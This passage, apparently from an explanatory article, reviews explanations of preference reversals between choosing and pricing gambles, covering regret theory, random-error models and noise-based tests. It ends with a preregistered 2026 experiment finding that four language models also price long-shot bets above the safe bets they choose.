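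Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) reported data inconsistent with contingent weighting. They suggest that the question changes how people combine probability and prize, but not the underlying value of each. Under some conditions, people seemed to add the two when rating a bet's attractiveness and multiply them when pricing it. Such a change in how people combine them still violates procedure invariance, even if the weights stay the same.

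### Regret theory

Even people who price honestly and weigh everything the same way in both tasks can still reverse if their preferences are circular, meaning they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden helped develop, explains how this could happen. According to the theory, people judge an option partly by comparing what they get with what they would have got from the other one, so an option's appeal depends on the alternative.

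Imagine a draw from ten numbered tickets:

| | Tickets 1–3 | Tickets 4–7 | Tickets 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$-bet** | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| **P-bet** | $6 | $6 | $0 |
| **Cash** | $4 | $4 | $4 |

To compare two options, our imaginary person takes the difference between them on each ticket, squares it, and credits the result to whichever option is ahead on that ticket. Squaring matters here because it makes one large regret count for more than several small ones.

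- **P-bet against $-bet:** The P-bet is ahead by $6 on four tickets (4 × 36 = 144), and the $-bet is ahead by $6 on three (3 × 36 = 108). She prefers the P-bet.
- **$-bet against cash:** The $-bet is ahead by $8 on three tickets (3 × 64 = 192), and the cash is ahead by $4 on seven (7 × 16 = 112). She prefers the $-bet.
- **Cash against P-bet:** The cash is ahead by $4 on three tickets (3 × 16 = 48), and the P-bet is ahead by $2 on seven (7 × 4 = 28). She prefers the cash.

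She prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $4, and $4 to the P-bet. By the same rule, her honest selling prices are about $4.75 for the $-bet and $3.63 for the P-bet. She therefore makes a standard reversal without any error in her pricing.

If this is the cause, the pattern should appear even when nobody prices anything. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal: Information-Processing Effect or Rational Non-transitive Choice?*, gave people only choice problems and reproduced it. In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (1991), they designed an experiment to exclude other explanations, including differences between choosing and valuing, the methods for eliciting prices, and the practice of paying for one randomly drawn task. They still found systematic intransitivity, in a pattern like that of earlier reversal experiments.

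That is good evidence that scale compatibility can't account for every circle, since people who only choose never answer in dollars. But it doesn't show how many people really have circular preferences, because someone who is unsure about three close choices will sometimes complete a circle by accident. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* presented the same choices more than once and used each person's inconsistencies to estimate an error rate for each choice. Someone who really holds circular preferences should show the same circle again. Very few people did, and the researchers concluded that they could keep the hypothesis that transitivity best describes the data.

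### Prices that aren't certainty equivalents

The economists Charles Holt (1986) and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra (1987) argued that the experiments might be at fault. Both arguments concern the independence axiom, which the BDM procedure relies on, as the first section explained.

Many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. If you divide both probabilities by four, many of the same people prefer the 20% chance of $45 to the 25% chance of $30. This violates independence, because each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the matching option in the first pair and a 75% chance of getting nothing.

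Suppose such a person is in an experiment that pays for one task in four, drawn at random. She must choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. If she thinks of the whole session as one large gamble, she is choosing only between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, on top of whatever she earns from the other tasks. She may well pick the $45 bet, though she would take the $30 if this were her only decision. Holt argued that random payment can distort recorded preferences in this way.

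Karni and Safra made a similar point about BDM itself. Suppose the random offer is $30 one time in four. If the seller asks for more than $30, she keeps the bet when that offer comes up, which gives her a 20% chance of $45 instead of a 25% chance of $30. She may prefer that, and so state a price above $30 even though she would choose $30 over the bet in a direct choice. This distortion differs from bet to bet, so the prices of two bets can be in the opposite order to their true certainty equivalents.

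This argument is a sound warning about BDM, but it doesn't convincingly explain reversals. In the first experiment of 1971, the students named selling prices without any random offers, and nobody was paid according to a randomly drawn task, yet standard reversals were more common than in the experiment with real play. Slovic and colleagues' students likewise just stated cash values for cinema passes and delayed payments. The objection also requires people to treat the bets and the procedure as one combined gamble, which seems a lot to expect of someone pricing a dozen bets in a row. Tversky and colleagues concluded that reversals can't be adequately explained by violations of independence or of the reduction axiom, which is the assumption that people treat a gamble over gambles as a single gamble with the probabilities multiplied out.

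### Sorting reversals with a sum of cash

A reversal alone doesn't show whether people have circular preferences or price the bets badly. To distinguish these explanations, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a third option, a fixed sum of money, and had people choose between it and each bet.

Take the person from the first section who chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $3. The fixed sum is $4, which lies between her two prices. If her prices are honest, she should prefer the $-bet to $4 and prefer $4 to the P-bet. Her two extra choices have four possible combinations:

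| $-bet or $4? | P-bet or $4? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $4 | Intransitive choices: both prices fit her choices, but the choices form a circle |
| $4 | $4 | Overpriced $-bet: she asked $5 for it but would rather have $4 |
| $-bet | P-bet | Underpriced P-bet: she asked $3 for it but would rather have it than $4 |
| $4 | P-bet | Both prices are wrong |

Her choices in the last three rows are transitive. In the second row, for example, she ranks $4 first, then the P-bet, then the $-bet.

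The experiment used 18 sets of two bets and a cash sum, covering a wide range of probabilities and prizes. Slovic and colleagues report that intransitive choices and underpriced P-bets each made up less than 10% of the reversals. In the remaining 80% or more, people overpriced the $-bet, whether or not they also underpriced the P-bet. Tversky and colleagues took this as evidence against regret theory, which requires intransitive choices to be the common cause. The result fits contingent weighting well, because that model implies that people overprice the $-bet and price the P-bet about right.

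The method can diagnose a reversal only when the fixed sum falls between the two prices. It also treats every answer as accurate, so one careless choice between a bet and $4 can move a case from one row to another.

The most direct reply to the 1990 paper is about delayed payments, which that paper also covered. *Diagnosing the causes of intertemporal preference reversals* reports similar levels of reversals, even after adjusting for the variability and imprecision of people's answers, but disputes the causes. It found substantial intransitivity in people's choices, and it found that people overvalued both options, by different amounts, compared with the values their choices implied. So the near absence of intransitivity in 1990 may not hold for reversals in general. Since this experiment used delays instead of risk, it doesn't overturn the diagnosis for gambles, and the best reading of the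 evidence there is still that most standard reversals come from overpriced $-bets.

### Bets that are hard to compare with money

Overpricing could come from the difficulty of comparing a bet with money, rather than from a fixed habit of weighing prizes more heavily. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that people have stable preferences but find some options hard to compare, and that pricing an option requires comparing it with money.

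By their measure, two options are easier to compare when they differ more in value and less in their features. Ease rises with |*v*ₓ − *v*ᵧ| / *d*(*x*, *y*), where the *v*s are the values and *d* is the distance between the options' features. In one of their examples, a bet pays $20 with a 20% chance and $3.20 otherwise. It is easy to see that a bet paying $27 with a 25% chance and $3 otherwise is better. Comparing the first bet with a sure $9 is harder, because you have to weigh its higher top prize against the low chance of winning it.

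In a direct choice between two options, difficulty comparing them makes answers noisy but doesn't push them toward either one. In many pricing experiments, the participant works down a list of sure amounts and marks where she would switch from the bet to the money. If she can't easily tell how the bet compares with a range of amounts, her switching point shifts toward the middle of the list. Shubatt and Yang call this a pull to the center.

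Imagine that a P-bet is worth $3.80 to someone, a $-bet is worth $3.50, and the list runs from $0 to $16, with its middle at $8. The P-bet is nearly a sure thing, so she can compare it with cash easily, and her answer drifts by only 2% of the distance to the middle, to $3.88. The $-bet is much harder to compare with cash, and her answer drifts by 20% of the distance, to $4.40. She prefers the P-bet throughout but prices the $-bet higher. (The percentages are made up for the example.)

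If the money scale causes the reversals, valuing the bets on a different scale should reduce them. One alternative is the probability equivalent, which is the chance of winning a fixed prize that would be exactly as good to a person as the bet. Suppose the fixed prize is $16 and the $-bet offers an 11/36 chance of $16. The $-bet's probability equivalent is then simply 11/36, while the P-bet's is harder to judge. Any drift in people's answers toward the middle of the probability scale would raise the P-bet's value, in line with the usual choice of the P-bet.

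Shubatt and Yang reproduced the classic reversal with money equivalents and found an analogous one with delayed payments. The aggregate reversal disappeared when participants valued bets in probabilities. It also disappeared for delayed payments when participants used time equivalents, stating how long a delay would make a fixed payment just as good. An aggregate reversal means that valuations and choices lean toward different options across the group, so individuals can still contradict themselves when there isn't one.

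This result doesn't by itself favor complexity over compatibility. If people give extra weight to whatever is in the same units as the answer, then answering in probabilities should also help the P-bet. Students tested by Slovic and colleagues had already shown a similar pattern, favoring the P-bet 73% of the time when they filled in probabilities and 76% of the time when they chose.

The two explanations differ on the direction of the error. If compatibility is the cause, a low-probability bet should be priced too high wherever the list begins and ends. If prices are pulled toward the middle of the list, the bet should be priced too high only if it is worth less than the middle price, and too low if it is worth more. Experimenters can test this by shifting the range of prices on the list. The earlier experiments are harder to judge this way because students could write down any selling price,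 without a list. Applying the pull-to-the-middle explanation to them requires assuming that each student had some range of plausible prices in mind.

Shubatt and Yang also have evidence from outside the reversal experiments. Across large sets of choices, people who faced the same problem again were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the most complex comparisons than on the simplest. The right explanation may combine the two ideas. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that people took significantly longer over choices that they later reversed, and they attribute this to both imprecise valuations and the overpricing that compatibility predicts.

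### Is a reversal irrational?

Whether a preference reversal is irrational depends partly on its cause. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden present regret theory as a case of consistent but non-transitive preferences, and the title of their 1989 paper includes the word "rational". A person with such preferences can also avoid a money pump, because she can see where the trades are leading and refuse the next one. If comparison complexity is the cause, a reversal is a mistake about one's own preferences.

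Lichtenstein and Slovic were reluctant to call the people in their experiments irrational, even the two who kept their answers after hearing about the money pump. Slovic's later work with Griffin and Tversky offers a reason for such reluctance. In their view, people often construct a preference while answering the question, instead of recalling one they already had. If they had no earlier ranking, neither answer misreports it, so the reversal doesn't show that they were dishonest or careless. Someone who acts on both answers can still lose money, however.

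The philosopher Isaac Levi offered a fuller defense. He held that a rational person may have to decide before she has resolved a conflict among her values. She then has several rankings of her options instead of one. She may choose any option that ranks first on at least one of them, and she can use a further consideration, such as safety, to pick among those options. Choosing an option then doesn't mean she prefers it.

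For example, suppose the $-bet is worth $3 to her on one ranking and $5 on another, while the P-bet is worth $3.85 on both. Neither bet is better on both rankings, so she is free to take either, and she takes the P-bet because it is safer. As a seller, she might insist on a price acceptable on both rankings, which means $5 for the $-bet and $3.85 for the P-bet. Her answers form a standard reversal, but she has not contradicted herself. The money pump also fails against her, because she never agreed to *buy* the $-bet for $5, which would be a bad deal on one of her rankings.

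A 2002 article in *Economics and Philosophy* objected that Levi's account fits at most about half of recorded reversals. If that is right, the account shows that some reversals can be permissible, but the rest need another defense.

It also isn't clear how many people feel the conflict that Levi describes. People take longer over choices they later reverse, which suggests that some of them do. But in the first experiment of 1971, the students who chose the P-bet and later priced the $-bet higher had been just as sure of their choice as those who didn't.

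## Can random error alone produce the human pattern?

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment in which participants faced the same small gambles up to 14 times over several weeks. One participant always refused a gamble when the prize was 5 or 7 cents, always took it at 16 cents, and sometimes took it at prizes in between. This kind of inconsistency produces reversals even in someone whose preference never changes.

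Suppose 1,000 people all prefer the P-bet. Each has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong bet and, independently, a 20% chance of putting the higher price on the wrong bet. On average, their answers come out like this:

| | Prices the P-bet higher | Prices the $-bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses the P-bet** | 640 | 160 |
| **Chooses the $-bet** | 160 | 40 |

Almost a third of these people reverse, but the two kinds of reversal are equally common. A slip only in pricing produces a standard reversal, a slip only in choosing produces the opposite one, and the two slips are equally likely. The two kinds remain equally common when some of the people prefer the $-bet. Equal error rates in pricing and choosing can therefore explain a high total rate of reversals, but not the asymmetry between the two kinds.

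Error rates that differ between choosing and pricing can explain some asymmetry. If the same 1,000 people choose wrongly 10% of the time and rank the prices wrongly 40% of the time, they make 360 standard reversals and 60 opposite ones.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed this error model in 1971, and Braga revisits it in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* Let *t* be the share of people who truly prefer the P-bet, *r* the error rate in choices, and *s* the error rate in price rankings. The asymmetry is then (2*t* − 1)(*s* − *r*). Standard reversals are more common than the opposite kind if most people prefer the P-bet and their prices are less reliable than their choices, or if most people prefer the $-bet and their choices are less reliable than their prices.

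The second case can reproduce the results of Grether and Plott's group that played for money. If 12% of people truly prefer the P-bet, 32% of choices are wrong and 8% of price rankings are wrong, the model gives about 266 standard reversals and 83 opposite ones per 1,000, very close to the experiment's rates of 264 and 84. This match is weak evidence for the model, because the model has three adjustable numbers and the results contain only three independent ones. The match also requires nearly a third of all choices to be mistakes.

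Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the random-error model for their own data. In their first experiment, students chose the P-bet slightly more than half the time but priced the $-bet higher 88% of the time. If they had one true preference throughout, they must have erred more than half the time in one of the tasks. Their two answers should then have conflicted more often than they agreed, but the answers agreed in 54% of pairs.

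### What one stable preference allows

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition that doesn't depend on a fixed error rate. Let *D* be a person's true value for the P-bet minus her true value for the $-bet. In each task she acts on *D* plus random noise and favors the P-bet if the total is above zero. The noise can be larger in one task than the other, but in both it is symmetric around zero, so an error of +$1 is as likely as one of −$1.

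1. Suppose she prefers the P-bet, so *D* is positive. Noise that is also positive can't change her answer, and the noise is positive half the time.
2. When the noise is negative, it changes her answer only if it is larger than *D*. She therefore favors the P-bet at least half the time.
3. This holds in both tasks, however noisy each one is. Her choice share *p* and her pricing share *q* are both at least one half.
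4. If she prefers the $-bet instead, the same reasoning makes both shares at most one half.

For example, suppose the P-bet is worth 50 cents more to her and the noise follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of $4 in choosing and $1 in pricing, she chooses the P-bet 55% of the time and prices it higher 69% of the time. With other amounts of noise, these shares could be 51% and 99%, but not 80% and 30%.

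The condition is weak in that it allows *p* and *q* to be almost 50 points apart. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that it is enough for the noise in both tasks to have the same median, so full symmetry isn't needed. Testing the condition on an individual takes many answers from the same respondent, which experimenters rarely get from people but can easily get from a language model.

### Errors that favor the $-bet

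Pricing errors may not be symmetric. If a person's attention lapses in the choice task, she is equally likely to pick either bet. If it lapses in the pricing task, she might state any amount between zero and the prize, which is much larger for the $-bet.

Braga calculates the effect of random pricing for a P-bet with a 97% chance of £8 and a $-bet with a 31% chance of £32. If each price is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the bet's prize, the price of the $-bet is above £8 three quarters of the time, and has an even chance of being the higher price the rest of the time. The $-bet therefore gets the higher price 87.5% of the time, even from someone who prefers the P-bet.

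Occasional random answers are enough to make standard reversals more common than opposite ones. Suppose someone values the P-bet at £7.50 and the $-bet at £7, and answers at random a quarter of the time in both tasks. By Braga's formula, she prices the $-bet higher 36% of the time but chooses it only 12.5% of the time. She therefore makes a standard reversal about 32% of the time and an opposite one 8% of the time. This four-to-one asymmetry arises even though her error rate is the same in both tasks, because a random price is more likely than a random choice to reverse her ranking of the bets.

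MacCrimmon and Smith suggested a milder version of this idea in 1986. A person who isn't sure what a bet is worth can state any price in a plausible range without being obviously wrong, and the range for the $-bet extends much higher. They also noted that the asymmetry should reverse if people answered in probabilities instead of prices. Loomes and Pogrebna illustrate this with a P-bet that offers a .7 chance of £15 and a $-bet that offers a .3 chance of £40. If asked what chance of £60 would be as good as each bet, a person can sensibly say anything up to 70% for the P-bet but only up to 30% for the $-bet. According to Loomes and Pogrebna, an experiment by Butler and Loomes (2007) found some evidence that people's uncertainty about their preferences varied in the way this explanation requires.

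Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested answers given as probabilities, using a reversed version of the BDM procedure. The participant starts with cash, for example $4, and states the lowest chance of winning a fixed prize, such as $16, that she would accept in exchange for the cash. Suppose she says 40%. If the computer then draws 55%, she gives up the $4 for a 55% chance of winning the prize. If it draws 30%, she keeps the $4.

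Participants reversed less often with this procedure than with ordinary cash prices. Collins and James attribute the remaining reversals to random error, using a model by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy in which people have stable preferences but sometimes choose against them, though they rarely pick an option that is plainly worse. Their explanation combines error with the response format because Blavatskyy's model does not account for the units in which people answer. Error therefore explains the reversals only after the experimenter has removed the cash response.

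They also found that relatively error-prone behavior could occur with fewer reversals. A procedure can therefore reduce reversals by matching people's choices better, without making people more rational.

Braga examines a different source of randomness. In the random preference theory of Loomes and Sugden, nobody makes errors, but each person has a collection of preferences and draws one at random for each decision. Imagine someone with three equally likely moods:

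| | P-bet is worth | $-bet is worth |
|---|---|---|
| **Mood 1** | $2 | $1.50 |
| **Mood 2** | $4 | $3.50 |
| **Mood 3** | $1 | $6 |

She chooses the P-bet in two of her three moods. But she prices the bets one at a time, possibly in different moods, and the P-bet gets the higher price in only three of the nine combinations of moods. She therefore makes a standard reversal 44% of the time and an opposite one 11% of the time. She favors the P-bet in more than half of her choices but less than half of her pricings, although she follows a consistent ranking in every mood.

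Braga concludes that some collections of preferences predict the usual asymmetry, but that they are hard to justify. In the third mood above, for example, the safe bet loses most of its value just when the long shot becomes most attractive. Such collections also can't explain why, in some experiments, the two kinds of reversal became equally common after repetition and feedback. Other, more plausible collections can explain this, but only if practice changes people's preferences as well as their accuracy.

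### Many answers from the same people

If reversals come from symmetric noise, averaging over repeated answers should remove most of them. Loomes and Pogrebna tested this by asking people the same questions several times.

They first show that noise can also distort the tests for circular preferences described in the last section. Suppose 100 people have transitive underlying preferences and are equally likely to choose either bet in a pair. When the alternative is a fairly high sum of cash, they choose the $-bet over the cash 27% of the time and the P-bet over the cash 7% of the time. If each answer is independent, 12 or 13 of them will prefer the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to the cash and the cash to the P-bet, while only two or three will have the opposite circular pattern. Under a standard statistical test, this imbalance would count as evidence of intransitive preferences. Using a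 single fixed sum of cash is therefore a risky way to test whether an individual's preferences are intransitive.

In Loomes and Pogrebna's first experiment, 101 people chose eight times between a 70% chance of £15 and a 30% chance of £40. They also chose four times between each bet and each of nine sure amounts from £4 to £12. Without asking anyone to name a price, Loomes and Pogrebna used these choices to estimate the amount at which each person was equally likely to take the bet or the cash. Only ten people had estimates that contradicted their usual choice between the bets. Nine of the ten did so in the standard direction, where the largest difference was £1.50.

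In the second experiment, 184 people made the repeated choices and also valued each bet four times, with BDM incentives. The bets were an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. To make valuing feel like choosing, Loomes and Pogrebna avoided words such as "price" and "sell" and had participants move a slider that always started at zero.

| Value of each bet comes from | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals | Average value, P-bet | Average value, $-bet |
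|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices against cash | 12 people | 1 person | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Median of four stated values | 117 people | 1 person | £8.87 | £18.32 |

Of the 117 people, 102 chose the P-bet on all eight occasions. Of those 102, 85 also valued the $-bet at more than the P-bet could pay, giving it a median value above £12.

These results violate the same-side condition. 127 people chose the P-bet all eight times. If they really preferred it, and the noise in their stated values was symmetric, no more than about half of them should have given the $-bet the higher median value. But 102 did, while three gave the bets equal values and 22 valued the P-bet more.

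Error that favors the $-bet could still produce this, but it would have to be very consistent from one bet to another. Participants who put a high value on one $-bet tended to put a high value on another, with a rank correlation of .92 (1 would mean exactly the same order of people). The correlation between the stated value of a $-bet and the value implied by the same person's choices was only .17. So people valued $-bets fairly consistently, but their valuations had little to do with their choices. That is hard to describe as random error, although Loomes and Pogrebna used only two main pairs of bets and recruited participants through one university.

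### How a mixed population can look unstable

Most experiments collect one choice and one set of prices from each person and then report group percentages. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a group can look much less stable than any of its members. Consider 100 people who all satisfy the same-side condition:

- Sixty prefer the P-bet. They always choose it, but their prices are so noisy that either bet is equally likely to get the higher one.
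- Forty prefer the $-bet. They always price it higher, but they choose between the bets as if by tossing a coin.

On average, 80 people choose the P-bet (60 + 20) and 30 price it above the other bet. Fifty people make standard reversals and nobody makes an opposite one, even though everyone's preferences are stable and their random errors are symmetric.

This example depends on the people who prefer the P-bet being erratic at pricing and the others being erratic at choosing. If everyone has the same amount of noise in each task, the gap can't be as large, but it can still reach 40 points. Suppose 80 people slightly prefer the P-bet and 20 strongly prefer the $-bet. If choices are accurate but prices are noisy, the 80 always choose the P-bet but price it higher only half the time, while the 20 favor the $-bet in both tasks. As a result, 80 people choose the P-bet and 40 price it higher.

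For the same-side condition to hold again for the whole group, preferences must also be symmetric around their average. The group then behaves like one person with the average preference.

O'Donoghue and colleagues checked these limits against two sets of data. The first has 323 earlier experiments, 314 from the preference-reversal literature and nine that compared single choices with lists of choices. The second has 424 experiments from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. In 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones, more people favored the safer option when choosing than when giving valuations.

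| What the test assumes besides stable preferences | If 80% choose the safer bet, the share valuing it higher must be at least | Earlier experiments outside the limits | Newer experiments outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical noise in both tasks | 80% | 67% rejected | 55% rejected |
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences, and symmetric preferences | 50% | 45% (20% rejected) | 23% (12% rejected) |
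| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences | 40% | 16% (9% rejected) | 4% (0.5% rejected) |
| Symmetric noise only | 30% | 11% (3% rejected) | 1% (none rejected) |

An experiment is "rejected" if it falls too far outside the limits for sampling error to explain it well. In the second row, the two shares must be on opposite sides of one half, and each must differ from one half by a statistically significant amount. This requirement lowers the figure for the earlier experiments from 45% to 20%.

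Researchers have usually made the comparison in the first row, which assumes that choosing and pricing are equally noisy. That assumption has little support, and if it is wrong, stable preferences will normally produce different percentages in the two tasks. In both of Grether and Plott's groups, fewer than half of the choices and fewer than half of the price rankings favored the P-bet, so their famous asymmetry is within the limits in the second row.

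But an experiment can pass these tests without giving much support to stable preferences. The limits in the second row still allow half of all possible combinations of the two shares. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment would also pass, because 51% of choices is not reliably different from 50%. If those choices had all reflected true preferences, at least half of the people choosing the P-bet should have priced it higher. That would be about 25% of the total, but the actual figure was 11.6%. To maintain that the students' preferences were stable, we would have to suppose that many of them chose almost at random, although they rated their preferences as fairly strong.

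Some results fall outside even the more generous limits. Of Slovic and colleagues' 200 students, 80% chose the P-bet and 29% priced it higher, a gap one point larger than symmetric noise alone allows. Sampling error could easily explain that one point, but it could not explain the distance from the 40% limit in the third row.

### A stricter test of the newer data

The newer experiments also recorded which choice and which valuation came from the same person, which allows stronger tests. O'Donoghue and colleagues arranged the 424 experiments into 84 groupings of four or six. Within each grouping, everyone answered the same valuation question, but the amount offered in the choice task varied from one experiment to the next.

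They then assumed that preferences and noise follow bell curves, that noise is unrelated to preferences, and that noise in one task is unrelated to noise in the other. Under these assumptions, they could estimate the average preference implied by people's choices and compare it with the average implied by their valuations. They rejected the hypothesis that the two averages were equal in 65 of the 84 groupings (77%) with one statistical method and in 69 (82%) with another.

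The same data therefore look mostly stable in one test and mostly unstable in another. For example, suppose people value a lottery at $30 on average, but when choosing, they are on average indifferent between it and $25.

- Offered $40, most people choose the cash, and most also value the lottery at less than $40. The answers look consistent.
- Offered $20, most choose the lottery, and most also value it above $20. Again nothing looks wrong.
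- Offered $27, most choose the cash, but most value the lottery above $27. Only this offer puts the two shares on opposite sides of one half.

Testing each offer separately misses the $5 difference unless an offer falls between $25 and $30. The stricter test combines several offers to estimate each task's dividing line, and it uses the link between each person's two answers. It also has more data, with about 815 people per grouping compared with 161 per experiment.

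Another test, which doesn't require bell curves, also found a problem with the random-error explanation. If someone values a lottery at $20 when the average valuation is $30, part of the gap is probably noise. Her true value is likely to be between $20 and $30, so she should usually choose the lottery over $20. O'Donoghue and colleagues looked at people whose valuations were very close to the amount offered in the choice task. If random error were the only cause, fewer than half should have chosen the safer option when that amount was below the average valuation, but 55% did.

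These rejections depend on more assumptions than the earlier ones, and at least one of those assumptions seems to be false. Both tests assume that preferences and noise are symmetric. Valuations would then be spread evenly around their average, but the median valuation was $2.77 above it. In some groupings, the tests may therefore be rejecting the assumed shape of the data rather than the stability of preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for every test they use.

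The differences also had no consistent direction. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of groupings by one method and 48% by the other. Much depended on the kind of comparison:

- **A sure amount against a lottery with two outcomes:** choices tended to be more cautious, as in the classic reversal.
- **A sure amount against a lottery with three outcomes:** valuations tended to be more cautious.
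- **Two lotteries with two outcomes each:** neither task was consistently more cautious.

If a general tendency to give money more weight inflated valuations, all three kinds of comparison should lean the same way. However, unlike in the classic design, participants in these experiments didn't put a separate cash price on each of two bets. They usually marked a row in a list to state the prize that would make one option as good as another. The results give good reason to doubt that people are always more cautious when they choose, but they are weaker evidence about the classic task, where a person has to put a cash price on a long shot.

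## Do language models choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher?

Language models did this in the one experiment that has tested it directly, reported in the spring 2026 LessWrong post from the first section. Four models chose the P-bet while pricing the $-bet higher about four times as often as they chose the $-bet while pricing the P-bet higher. They still did so at their highest reasoning settings, though less often. The study was preregistered, but its preprint is still in progress and it has not been peer reviewed. There seems to be no replication, and no other published study in which a model both chose between two gambles and priced them.

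### How the experiment worked

The models were Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview from Google, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. The experimenter asked each model questions about 36 pairs of gambles.

Twenty-eight of the 36 pairs were reversal pairs, each with a P-bet and a $-bet. The two bets' expected values were nearly equal in some pairs and modestly different in others. An invented example is a 90% chance of $7 (expected value $6.30) against a 25% chance of $25 ($6.25). The amounts were small, with top prizes between $10.04 and $32.65. The other eight pairs were dominance checks, in which one bet is simply better, for example a 60% chance of $12 against a 50% chance of $10.

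The experimenter wrote the questions in three formats:

- **Neutral decimal**, the primary format, gave probabilities as decimals.
- **Neutral fraction** gave them as fractions in a bulleted list.
- **Endowed choice** used decimals but described the choice in terms of owning the gambles.

The third format deals with a possible mismatch in the first two. A selling price implies that the seller owns the gamble, but an ordinary choice between two gambles doesn't.

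For each pair, the model faced one choice question and two pricing questions, ten times each at its lowest reasoning setting and ten times each at its highest. Altogether that makes:

36 pairs × 3 formats × 3 questions × 4 models × 2 settings × 10 repetitions = 25,920 stateless calls

The main results come from the 28 reversal pairs in the primary format. For each pair, model and setting, there are ten choices between the two bets and ten prices for each bet, or 30 answers in total.

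### Measuring disagreement without a memory

Because stateless calls don't produce matched answers, the experimenter calculated how often a choice drawn at random would disagree with two prices drawn at random. If *p* is the choice share and *q* is the pricing share, then:

inconsistency rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

The first term is the rate of standard reversals, and the second is the rate of opposite ones. In the post's example, eight of ten choices are for the P-bet, so *p* is .80. The $-bet has the higher price in 60% of comparisons and the P-bet in 30%, and the other 10% are ties. Half of the ties count toward the P-bet, so *q* is .35.

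- Standard reversals: .80 × .65 = .52
- Opposite reversals: .20 × .35 = .07
- Inconsistency rate: .52 + .07 = .59

Random matching isn't the only way to pair up the answers, so the experimenter also reports the smallest disagreement that any matching could produce. Imagine 100 choices and 100 price comparisons in the proportions above. Eighty choices and 35 comparisons favor the P-bet. The most generous matching pairs all 35 of those comparisons with choices of the P-bet, which leaves 45 choices of the P-bet to pair with comparisons that favor the $-bet. The other 20 choices and 20 comparisons all favor the $-bet, so they agree. At least 45 of the 100 pairs must therefore disagree. In general:

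minimum disagreement = |*p* − *q*|

Matching the answers to produce as many disagreements as possible would give 85. If the model answered all three questions in one session and kept the same overall shares, its rate of contradiction could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. The 59% figure applies to separate sessions, where one answer can't influence another.

This makes it risky to compare the models' inconsistency rate with the total rate in human experiments. In the first experiment of 1971, students chose the P-bet in 51.0% of pairs and priced it higher in 11.6%. Matching their choices and prices at random would give an inconsistency rate of about 51%, but the students reversed in 45.6% of pairs because their two answers were related. The asymmetry between standard and opposite reversals equals *p* − *q* however we match the answers, so it is the better figure for comparing models with people.

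Comparing separate batches of answers is not unusual in itself. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe experiments in which one group of people chooses between two lotteries and another group sees the same choice as one row in a list. The researchers compare the share of each group that chooses the safer lottery.

Ten answers to a question give only a rough estimate of *p* or *q*. Errors in these estimates tend to cancel out in the inconsistency rate and the asymmetry, but not in the minimum disagreement, which counts every gap as positive. If a model chose by coin toss and drew both prices at random from the same range, its true gap would be zero, but the average gap measured from samples this small would be about .16. The published minimums are therefore somewhat too high, especially if the models' answers varied a lot.

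### What the four models did

| Average across the four models | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reversals | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Opposite reversals | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |
| Asymmetry (points) | 29.4 | 20.1 |

(The last row comes from subtracting the second row from the first.)

An inconsistency rate of 48.4% means little by itself, since answering at random would give 50%. But random answers that favored neither bet would produce equal numbers of standard and opposite reversals. These models produced about four standard reversals for every opposite one. The difference between the two rates, 29.4 points, is within the range of about 10 to 39 points found in the human experiments.

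At the highest reasoning settings, the inconsistency rate fell by more than a third. Standard reversals fell by 35% and opposite ones by 44%, but standard reversals still made up about four fifths of the total. The minimum disagreement fell by only about a fifth, which suggests that part of the improvement came from steadier answers.

Not every pair followed the usual pattern. If *p* had been at least as large as *q* for every pair and model, the minimum disagreement would equal the asymmetry, but it is higher. The difference implies that cases where *q* exceeded *p* contributed about 2.4 of the 34.2 points of minimum disagreement at the lowest settings and 3.5 of the 27.1 points at the highest. Some of these cases probably come from the small samples.

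Inconsistency fell in all four models but remained substantial in each. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least, with DeepSeek and Gemini in between. This doesn't show that Claude benefits more from reasoning in general, because each company defines its own lowest and highest settings.

Longer answers might explain some of the improvement. The models wrote an average of 47.3 tokens (short pieces of text) at the lowest settings and 452.4 at the highest, and a model that writes out a calculation may then follow it. But Gemini became more consistent even though its visible answers became slightly shorter, from 52.1 tokens to 47.9. The length of the visible answer therefore can't explain all of the improvement. The amount of reasoning still could, because Gemini's reported token counts also included reasoning that didn't appear in the answer. The experimenter proposes a further study that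 varies the reasoning setting and the answer length separately.

### Checks for simpler explanations

Technical failures can't account for the results. All the planned calls went through, no model refused outright, and only nine answers in 25,920 were unreadable. The experimenter didn't ask again when an answer was malformed; asking again could have favored some kinds of answer. Preregistration also left less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

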